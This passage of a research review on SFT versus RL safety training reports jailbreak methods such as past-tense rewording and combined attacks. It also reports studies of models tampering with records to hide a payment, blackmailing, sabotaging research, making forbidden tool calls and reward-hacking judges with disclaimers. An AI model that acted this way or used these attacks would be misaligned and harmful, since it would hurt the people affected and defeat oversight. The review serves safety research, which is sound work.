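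With a suitable teacher, imitation alone protected models fairly well against an adaptive attack. Pathmanathan and Huang ran PAIR for eight rounds against two student models before and after supervised fine-tuning. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 68% on Llama-3.2-1B.

They also found that many failures were a matter of chance. When they sampled eight answers to a prompt on which a student had failed, often more than half were safe. The unsafe answers tended to leave the student's internal activity closer to that of the model before safety training. Choosing the answer whose internal activity was furthest from the old model's reduced successful attacks on WildJailbreak by 31.3% after SFT and 35.3% after GRPO, but somewhat reduced general ability. Since this still helped after GRPO, RL had not removed whatever remained of the old behaviour.

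### What the studies held constant

None of these comparisons separates the algorithm claim from the own-answers claim, because in every one SFT trained the model on answers it hadn't written itself. Kim and colleagues' experiment is still the best controlled in the table.

| Study | Prompts | Source of the SFT answers | Compute | Test judge and RL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Same | DeepSeek-R1 | Not reported | Different models, but similar in kind on AttaQ |
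| Zhang and colleagues | More for SFT | Stock refusals or copied reasoning | Not reported | Same phrase check, then Llama Guard |
| *SAVeR²* | Different | Other models | Not matched | Different on most tests |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Apparently the same | Larger teacher models | RL was extra | Same model |
| Kim and colleagues | Same | DeepSeek-R1 | Similar | Different models |

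## What still gets past models trained by either method?

Current models refuse most harmful requests that users make plainly. They do worse when the wording of a request, the conversation around it or the form of the output differs from what they saw in training. Most of the models in these tests were trained with both SFT and RL, so their failures show the limits of the two methods combined and only occasionally the limits of either one alone.

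### A change of tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of 100 harmful requests up to 20 times as a question about the past. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged any of the resulting answers harmful. They also tried the future tense.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
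|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Extra attempts explain only part of the increase in successful attacks, since a single past-tense rewrite worked 57% of the time on GPT-4o. Most of the models were trained with SFT and RLHF. R2D2, the most vulnerable, had SFT, DPO and further training against attack strings found by search, so penalizing bad answers did not prevent the failure either.

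Defending against one attack gave little protection against another. According to a Llama-3 judge, attack strings optimized on a different model succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% against the newer GPT-4o, while the success rate of past-tense requests rose from 47% to 65% between the same two models.

Refusals carry over much better between languages than between tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier studies in which preference training in English also worked in other languages. They suggest, without testing it, that a model represents the same sentence similarly in two languages but has to represent different tenses differently. Another possibility is that models have learned to answer questions about the past because many of them are harmless questions about history. The past-tense attack worked less well on harassment and disinformation, where a request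 is more likely to contain words that show it is harmful.

Reasoning did not eliminate this weakness. Summaries of o1-preview's reasoning often mentioned that a request might be harmful, but the model then treated it as a question about history. Its answers tended to be less specific, however, and the Llama-3 judge put the success rate at 50% instead of 78%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used SFT to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist the past-tense attack. They paired 394 past-tense versions of half the requests with a stock refusal, then tested the model on the other half. When refusals made up 2% of the training mixture, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the borderline requests. (With only 50 test requests, the attack's true success rate could still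 be as high as about 6%.) Imitated refusals therefore transferred well to new topics once the training data included past-tense requests.

Later work got much of this benefit without any past-tense examples. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, added about 50 examples of reasoning about plainly harmful requests to the SFT data of s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model. The success rate of past-tense requests fell from 88.6% to 16.8%, and that of direct requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. Using the past tense therefore still more than tripled the retrained model's failure rate. *PAST2HARM* (2026) found that past-tense requests also worked on newer systems that generate images, though less often against the strongest model when the attacker had only a few attempts.

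### New combinations and distant prompts

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, combined attacks that each mostly failed against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. The title attributes the weakness to RL, but the model's safety training also included deliberative alignment, which has an SFT stage, and the study did not compare the model with an SFT-only version.

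A failure rate of 71.4% rules out the strongest form of the claim, in which RL-trained refusals hold up against nearly any new attack. It doesn't show whether RL made the model safer or less safe, because that depends on how often an SFT-only version would have failed. The percentages are also coarse because they represent one and five harm categories out of seven.

Measuring how refusals fall off as prompts become less like the training data would be more informative. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) does this for SFT. It fine-tunes three open models on 47 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, chosen because each has many close neighbours, and tests the models on 2,999 other prompts at varying distances. It calculates the distance between two prompts from the model's internal representations of them.

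If SFT gives general robustness, refusals should increase about as much for distant prompts as for close ones. If it only teaches the model to recognize similar attacks, the increase should shrink with distance. Running RL on the same 47 prompts would give a second curve to compare with the first. The distance might not reflect what matters for refusal, though. A past-tense rewrite keeps the topic and most of the words of the original, so it could count as close and still get past the model.

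Yong and Bach's 50 training examples contained no jailbreaks, yet they cut s1.1-7B's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 90.7% to 19.7%. A Llama model trained on the same examples still failed 24.6% of the time, and using all of the roughly 1,000 examples in the STAR-1 collection lowered that only to 21.4%. Reasoned refusals of plain requests evidently protect against many unfamiliar attacks, but adding more of them soon helps little. Yong and Bach conclude that the training data should include adversarial prompts.

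Methods that do include such prompts can reach perfect scores. *SAVeR²* (2026) raised the share of WildJailbreak prompts that Qwen3-4B-Thinking withstood from 84% to 100%. However, WildJailbreak is a fixed collection, and an attacker can write prompts that aren't in it.

### Reasoning training that weakens refusals

A model can also lose its refusals without any attack. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics made models more likely to answer harmful requests, which left open whether RL would do the same. Yong and Bach tested models trained by either method to reason about mathematics, code or science. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%. These rates include some weak answers, because the judge counted a mostly unhelpful reply as harmful if it contained one useful detail.

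One cause is what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which a model recognizes that a request is harmful, then invents an innocent reason to help. Asked for a defamatory letter, it might note that the accusations are false and then assume that the user is writing a novel. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly answered "unsafe" at least 95% of the time.

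The problem appeared in models whose reasoning training was SFT alone, such as s1.1, and in two that Yong and Bach list as trained by RL alone. But one of those two, Nvidia's Nemotron model, started from a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason through SFT. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is better evidence that RL on mathematics can weaken refusals too. It counts against assuming that RL will protect refusals a model has already learned simply because RL tends to change the model less, but one model can't show which method does more damage.

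To test whether the invented excuses mattered, Yong and Bach found two directions in the internal activity of the Qwen model that s1.1-7B started from, one associated with compliance and one with seeing a request as harmful. They then measured s1.1-7B's activity along these directions as it reasoned. Across 102 examples, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, the compliance score changed by only −0.2 and the harmfulness score by 0.1. Pushing the activity back towards "harmful" after an excuse restored many refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses helped cause the failures, at least in a model trained by SFT.

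*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) found that reasoning models can recognize harm and then go wrong in later steps. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2026), Yan, Xu and colleagues report that strengthening a model's reasoning can make it less aligned.

Mixing the same 50 safety examples into about 1,000 reasoning examples restored refusals on more than 95% of direct requests without reducing scores in mathematics and science. The repaired model still made excuses in its reasoning before about 37% of its safe answers, but it refused anyway.

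### Long conversations and multi-step tasks

Most safety training and testing uses single messages, so long conversations are a natural place to look for failures. *Automating Deception* (2025) found that including earlier turns of conversation raised the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o by about 12 percentage points on average, with a similar pattern in the GPT-5 series. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed close to zero with or without the earlier turns. The effect also depended on the type of request, and earlier turns made GPT-4o harder to attack when the request was for offensive content.

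Multi-turn attacks can succeed without a long conversation. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 succeeded, three on the first message and one on the second, so these failures don't look like refusals wearing down over time. Fifteen conversations are too few to compare the models, especially since the attacking model refused to continue on three turns against Gemini.

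Multi-step work creates a different difficulty, because each request can look like ordinary office work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models act as assistants on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then left a $35,000 payment to the founder out of a draft reply to a suspicious investor, and removed the payment from the asset records. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes to imply approval.

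Over 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with records every time, GPT-5.5 13 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly against two models, so the counts are not a ranking. But they show that several 2026 models will help hide evidence without a jailbreak. To recognize the harm, a model had to connect the request with files it had read earlier, which it can't practise on isolated requests.

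### From words to actions

Tool use is further from chat training, because a model with tools can do harm regardless of what it writes. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces such as a pharmaceutical company. All six sometimes refused in words but still made a forbidden tool call. One experiment had about 17,400 runs across three types of system prompt. Even under the type that told models to check authorization first, there were 219 such cases.

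The scoring makes some of these cases look worse than they were. Cartagena and Teixeira graded the model's last message, after all its tool calls. A model that opened a patient file, read it and then declined to share it would count as a failure, just like one that exported the file. But in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which tested open models, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

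*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap more directly by giving five open models matched versions of 384 harmful requests, with and without tools. It reports how often a model made an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused in chat. Readers can use its overall rates to calculate the same figure for requests the model had not refused.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on refused requests | Unsafe calls on other requests |
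|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call when it refused the request in chat, but Qwen's chat refusals did not reliably predict its behavior with tools. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is misleading, because it used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from the wording rather than the availability of tools. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the gap but did not close it. On requests Qwen refused in chat, its rate of unsafe calls was 63% with a neutral prompt and 39% with the reminders.

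Gupta and colleagues found part of the cause in the models' internal activity. In four of the five models, a signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all rather than a safe one.

Training on chat can still reduce harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* used SFT on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls. In some models, this reduced harmful calls and left harmless ones largely intact. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%. The experiment used one training run per setting, so it shows that copied refusals can carry over to actions but not how reliably.

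Anthropic's experience is similarly mixed. Chat-based RLHF left Claude 4 prone to blackmail in tests with tools, while SFT on chats containing well-explained ethical advice nearly eliminated the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on its pretraining where safety training gives it too little guidance. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in a test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to resemble the test.

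Training on scenarios like those in the test had narrower effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Developers can also train refusals in the agent setting. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes supervised methods that combine refusals with examples of safe tool use, and RL methods that let a model practise in a sandbox. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) uses an agent's own failures to create supervised examples of better behaviour. After this training, the agent complied with 14.1% of harmful requests about fraud, down from 75.0%. The training was less effective against malicious instructions hidden in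 the material an agent reads, which the AgentDojo test measures. In that test's email tasks, attacks still succeeded 56.2% of the time, down from 84.0%.

### Why the failures overlap

RL explores different answers to the training prompts, but it doesn't supply new prompts. If the prompts include no past-tense questions or tool calls, neither method directly trains the model to handle them. RL also needs a reward model that detects the failure, and the reward model may miss it on unfamiliar requests. The GPT-4 and Llama-3 judges must have disagreed on at least 23 of the 100 past-tense requests to GPT-4o.

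The methods differ more in how they fix a known gap. SFT can close it with a few hundred examples or fewer, but the model may then give stock refusals to harmless requests too. Yong and Bach's comparison of safety methods for Llama reasoning models suggests that the gains from RL depend on the answers the model gives before RL training.

| Safety training | Type | Failures on StrongREJECT | Failures on WildJailbreak |
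|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | SFT | 22.3% | 47.0% |
| 50 examples from STAR-1 | SFT | 8.1% | 24.6% |
| All of STAR-1 | SFT | 7.8% | 21.4% |
| DAPO | RL | 3.2% | 27.1% |
| RECAP | RL from flawed reasoning | 0.3% | 11.3% |

DAPO, a standard RL algorithm, did better than STAR-1 on direct requests and worse on jailbreaks. RECAP did best on both. It starts some of the model's answers from flawed reasoning and rewards the model for recovering, so the model trains on situations it might rarely produce by itself. The training data differed between methods, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result matches the earlier evidence that models need practice at recovering from a bad start.

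Kim and colleagues have already trained matched SFT and RL models on single messages, so a controlled comparison could be extended to tool use. Giving both models the same harmful requests with and without tools would show whether refusals carry over to actions better under one method than the other, although models with 1.5 billion parameters may be too small to use the tools reliably.

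## How far can the reward model carry the training?

RL directly teaches a model to avoid a harmful answer only if some training prompt elicits that answer and the reward model scores it as harmful. Developers therefore have to cover the requests a model may receive and the harmful answers it may give.

If no training prompt asks for the defamatory letter in the form of a short story, the reward model has no such story to score, and more training on the same prompts leaves that gap as it was. If a prompt does ask for the story and the model writes it, the reward model may wrongly score it as safe. RL may then make the story more likely, and more training on the same prompts can make the error worse.

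Gaps in the reward model's data can also cause errors. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from OpenAI. After the first RL run on human safety comparisons, the model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set, which also gave it a perfect safety score. The comparisons had included too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model hadn't learned to give such refusals low scores.

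### When a harmful answer pays

Take a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training. A harmful letter has helpfulness 1. With probability $q$ the reward model doesn't notice the harm and gives it 1 for safety; otherwise it gives 0. The letter's expected reward is then $q$. A refusal is safe but less helpful, and scores 0.4. If the model writes the letter with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses, its expected reward is $pq + 0.4(1-p)$, and the gradient on the log-odds of writing the letter is

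$$p(1-p)(q-0.4)$$

Training makes the letter less likely when $q < 0.4$ and more likely when $q > 0.4$. Above 0.4, rewards from the reward model therefore train the model to defame people. A prompt that never appears in training contributes no such term.

The threshold depends on the best safe answer available. If the model can offer a template for reporting facts that scores 0.7, the letter gets a higher average reward only when $q$ exceeds 0.7, so good safe alternatives give some protection against the reward model's mistakes. A pass-or-fail safety reward gives more protection, because a refusal always gets 1 and the letter gets $q$ on average, so the letter can tie with the refusal but never beat it. Rewarding helpfulness on harmful requests makes a model more useful, but it also means that a harmful answer the reward model misses can score higher than a safe one.

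An average miss rate is a poor estimate of $q$. A reward model that misses 10% of harmful answers overall might miss 2% of ordinary letters and 60% of letters written as stories. A model that happens to try stories during training would earn an average reward of 0.6 for them.

### How often judges miss harm

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful, and on versions of those answers that another model had rewritten in different styles. A human annotator who saw only the rewritten versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the rewriting should not have changed the judges' verdicts. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each judge called safe.

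| Judge | Original | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With only 50 harmful answers, each one counts for 2 percentage points, and the HarmBench classifier's true miss rate on stories could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. ShieldGemma is already past the break-even point of 0.4 on the original answers. The HarmBench classifier is well below it on those and close to it on stories, though nobody wrote the stories to deceive it. (Text added on purpose to sway a judge can do far more damage.)

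Answers produced by jailbreaks are harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, four judges did little better than chance. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, since on one model's answers, the judge JailJudge rated a random harmful answer above a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. But people labelled only answers that a separate judge had flagged as harmful. This filter removed the many obvious refusals, which any judge would get right, so the result overstates how badly a judge would do over a whole training run.

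The evidence on language is thinner. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built on African languages and local policies, found that most guard models did worse on localized content. Two specialized multilingual guard models, PolyGuard and CultureGuard, had their highest miss rates in English, so training a judge for more languages may weaken it in English. But *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tested 13 recent language models and found that those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were about as safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in widely used languages. That result is about the models, not their judges, and a judge that missed more harm in Swahili would make a real gap look smaller.

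A judge's ratings also depend on how its instructions are worded, more in some domains than in others. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of the same judging instructions. On identical answers from DeepSeek V3, the measured rate of harm ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across all the answers tested, the rate moved by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests and 4.3 for chemical and biological ones. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which wording was right. But if a developer uses such a judge as a reward, editing a sentence of its prompt can change the safety standard the model is trained to meet.

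Combining judges may not fix their mistakes, because they often make the same ones. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm instead of a written verdict. Of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev judged 30 (11.2%) safe with at least 93% confidence. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard confidently missed similar shares. If the judges' mistakes were independent, Llama Guard would have missed about 3 of Jev's 30, but it missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16.

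Stronger models did little better on such cases. Two human annotators checked answers from the end of RL training and found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. The annotators often disagreed, though, and never both called one of these answers harmful, so some of Jev's misses may be cases with no clear correct label.

### Training against an imperfect score

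Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is heavily optimized against an imperfect reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons instead, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, either by RL or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

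With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for the first and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for the second, so training can go further before the gold score starts to fall when $\beta$ is small. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance.

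DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for RL to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Training that penalizes a fixed set of bad answers can therefore also over-optimize.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain grows roughly as

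$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

A bigger KL budget stops helping once $K$ reaches about $\log M$, and going beyond that risks overoptimization. More data helps very slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires four times the $\log M$, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. But it describes average reward over ordinary prompts, and an attacker is likely to pick prompts on which the reward model is worst. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind therefore looks like a weak way to extend safety, and developers have tried several others.

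### Rules, policies and co-trained attackers

Mu and colleagues split the judgement into small questions. Does the answer decline? Does it apologize briefly? Does it criticize the user? Does it contain part of what the user asked for? A grader model gives the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and a linear formula adds these to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

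$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ so that a good refusal of a harmful request outranks a judgmental one, which outranks compliance. They labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. If the developer's rules change, the researchers can rewrite a question and refit the weights in minutes. Human reviewers compared the resulting model with two other RL-trained models.

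| Safety signal in RL | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is a kind of average that drops when either of the two rates is low. The rules produced most of the safety of the safest model, with far fewer needless refusals. They also depended on a capable grader. The largest grader answered 93.6% of the small questions correctly and the smallest 43.8%, and weaker graders led to more needless refusals.

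In one variant, the researchers trained safety only by imitation, using SFT on model-written answers that the rules had approved, and then ran RL for helpfulness alone. The resulting model was moderately safer than the helpfulness-only baseline, but less safe than when the rules also supplied the RL reward. This favours RL, though the later helpfulness training may have undone some of what SFT taught. Using the rule-based reward without the SFT gave good safety but more over-refusal.

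The developer can also give the reward model a written policy. Yuan and colleagues score safety against the written specification for each category of request. In principle, the developer can then cover defamatory fiction by adding a sentence to the policy instead of collecting examples. This works only if the judge follows the text, and Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that judges often don't. They gave 13 judges altered policies, one of which declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed over 15%. With the ordinary policy, they were about as accurate as with no policy.

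Most of the judges had no trouble applying an absurd policy that banned only ball sports, so the difficulty wasn't a general failure to follow instructions. Changing the labels from "safe" and "unsafe" to "1" and "2" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed. A developer could easily try this, though nobody in the study trained a model on the resulting scores. When prompts contained new slang or recent events that the judges didn't know about, a short explanation raised their F1 by 0.06 on average.

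The resistance matters most when a developer revises its rules. For example, when OpenAI moved to safe completions, a judge still applying the old standard would have given lower scores to the general answers that the new policy allows. OpenAI may have trained its reward model to avoid this, whereas Alloula and colleagues only prompted theirs.

Both approaches improve the scoring of answers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the training prompts are produced. One model plays both an attacker, which rewrites a seed request to get past the defender's refusals, and the defender, which answers it. WildGuard scores the exchange, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains for a safe answer. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, which penalizes a defender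 that refuses everything.

The two models compared below both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and had RL and the same kind of extra SFT to preserve conversational ability. Only the source of the prompts differed.

| Test | Start | RL on fixed prompts | RL with self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
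| HarmBench, adversarial | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The first four rows are attack success rates. Self-play lowered three of them and left DAN unchanged, with almost no loss on XSTest. It also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. Because new prompts alone can produce gains of this size, comparisons between RL and SFT may be misleading when the prompts differ.

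Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. Roughly, the defender can always refuse and score zero, so at equilibrium no attack can push its score below zero. But a harmful answer that the reward model, WildGuard, misses counts as a win for the defender and a loss for the attacker. The attacker is therefore rewarded for finding harm that WildGuard detects and discouraged from searching for harm that it misses. As a result, self-play fills gaps in the prompts but doesn't correct WildGuard's errors.

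Attackers can also exploit the opposite mistake. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an attacker trained only on a judge's score can learn prompts whose answers score as unsafe but have drifted from the original harmful request. Its method therefore rewards the attacker only when its prompt stays close to that request.

### Can a model become safer than its judge?

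A defender of RL can reply that the reward model doesn't have to score every case correctly. The model being trained might learn a general idea of harm from the cases scored correctly and apply it to the rest.

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in safety. They trained two open chat models with GRPO, using Jev's probability that an answer was harmless as the reward on harmful prompts. They used a separate guard model to find harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. In the main run, on Llama-3.1-8B, these fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. The rate fell in all 11 runs with this reward, significantly in seven. Harm that Jev could detect mostly fell faster, so the remaining harm was increasingly the kind it missed, but the total still shrank, as the reply predicts.

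Part of this may have a simpler explanation than generalization. A confident pass means that Jev put the probability of harm below 7%, so confident passes can still receive slightly different rewards. Suppose Jev gives seven refusals a 1% chance of being harmful and one subtly defamatory letter 6%. The letter's reward is only 0.05 lower, but GRPO divides by the spread within the group, so the letter gets a weight of −2.65, the same as if it had failed outright.

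Rounding the reward to 0 or 1 discards the reward model's uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues did this, the rate of harmful answers that the reward model passed as safe rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. On harmful prompts, these missed answers now earned the same reward as a refusal, and a separate reward for not refusing harmless prompts may have pushed the model towards answering. Attack success on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16%, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem. The absolute rates of missed harm are uncertain, because human annotators judged only 13.3% of the suspected misses they checked to be harmful.

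Liu and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence. Their models, trained with WildGuard as the judge, also did better under attacks scored by the HarmBench classifier or GPT-4o. Under the PAIR attack, the 14-billion-parameter model's failure rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The gains therefore weren't limited to the training judge's scores. But judges' blind spots overlap so much that agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it looks.

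Mathematics allows a cleaner test because the right answer is known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic problems with a language model as the judge. As a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of its test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, but the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of 12 pairings of model and judge. Rewarding the models directly for correct answers raised the larger one's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less.

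Arithmetic may be an unfavourable case, since a model can't deduce the right sum from a judge's approval, whereas a chat model already knows how to refuse. The safety results suggest that a trained model can somewhat outperform its judge when the score is graded and harmful answers score zero. Neither study tested a reward like $h \times s$, under which a harmful answer that the judge misses can score higher than a refusal.

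### Supervised data from the same judge

SFT on answers that a judge has approved, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training and *ThinkSafe*, has the same blind spots as the judge. If the judge passes a defamatory story, the story goes into the training set and the model learns to copy it.

How much harm gets through depends on the selection rule. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge misses 11% of those. If the developer keeps every answer that passes, about 1.2% of the training set is harmful. If the developer instead samples eight answers and keeps the one with the highest $h \times s$, a harmful answer that slips through will beat the refusals, and the share becomes

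$$1-(1-0.10\times 0.11)^8 \approx 8.5\%$$

In that case, the filter has removed hardly any of the harm. Filtering this way is best-of-$n$ sampling, for which Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall as for RL. The pressure is milder when selection happens only once. Choosing the best of eight answers moves the distribution by a KL divergence of $\log 8 - 7/8 \approx 1.2$, and the distribution moves no further unless the developer repeats the process with the new model.

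Another advantage of a fixed training set is that people can read it before training starts. Each of Lee and colleagues' RL runs produced 76,800 answers, far more than anyone would check by hand. But human checkers can miss problems too. Some of the annotators Mu and colleagues employed preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to a user in another country.

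## Can a model earn the safety reward without becoming safer?

A model can earn a higher safety score without becoming safer if the reward model's errors follow a pattern. For example, if the reward model tends to miss harm in answers that open with an apology, the model in training can learn to apologize and then write a defamatory letter anyway. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer meant the score to measure. Random errors give the model no pattern to exploit.

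### A disclaimer that pays

OpenAI's safe-completion reward multiplies an answer's helpfulness score by its safety score. Suppose the reward model gives a letter containing false accusations an intermediate safety score, and the model in training then adds a note saying that the letter is only an illustration and that false accusations are wrong.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
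| Letter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Letter with the note | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Informative refusal | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Adding the note doubles the letter's reward and raises it above the refusal's, although the user can delete the note and send the letter. With helpfulness at 0.9, the letter earns more than the refusal whenever its safety score is above $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$.

GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, so even a lead of 0.04 matters. If seven of eight answers are informative refusals and one is the letter with the note, the letter gets a weight of +2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38.

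A KL penalty can limit the damage. Suppose the starting model writes the letter with the note 1% of the time and otherwise gives the informative refusal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy, which reweights the starting model's responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$, writes the letter only 1.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$ it writes the letter 36% of the time, and with no penalty it always does.

These numbers are invented, and the first safety score of 0.3 is itself a mistake, because Yuan and colleagues intended intermediate scores only for borderline violations. The trick therefore works only when the reward model is uncertain, as it may well be about dual-use requests. Some warnings do make an answer safer, such as a note on a medicine's maximum dose, so a developer can't simply penalize every warning.

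### Other tricks for other rewards

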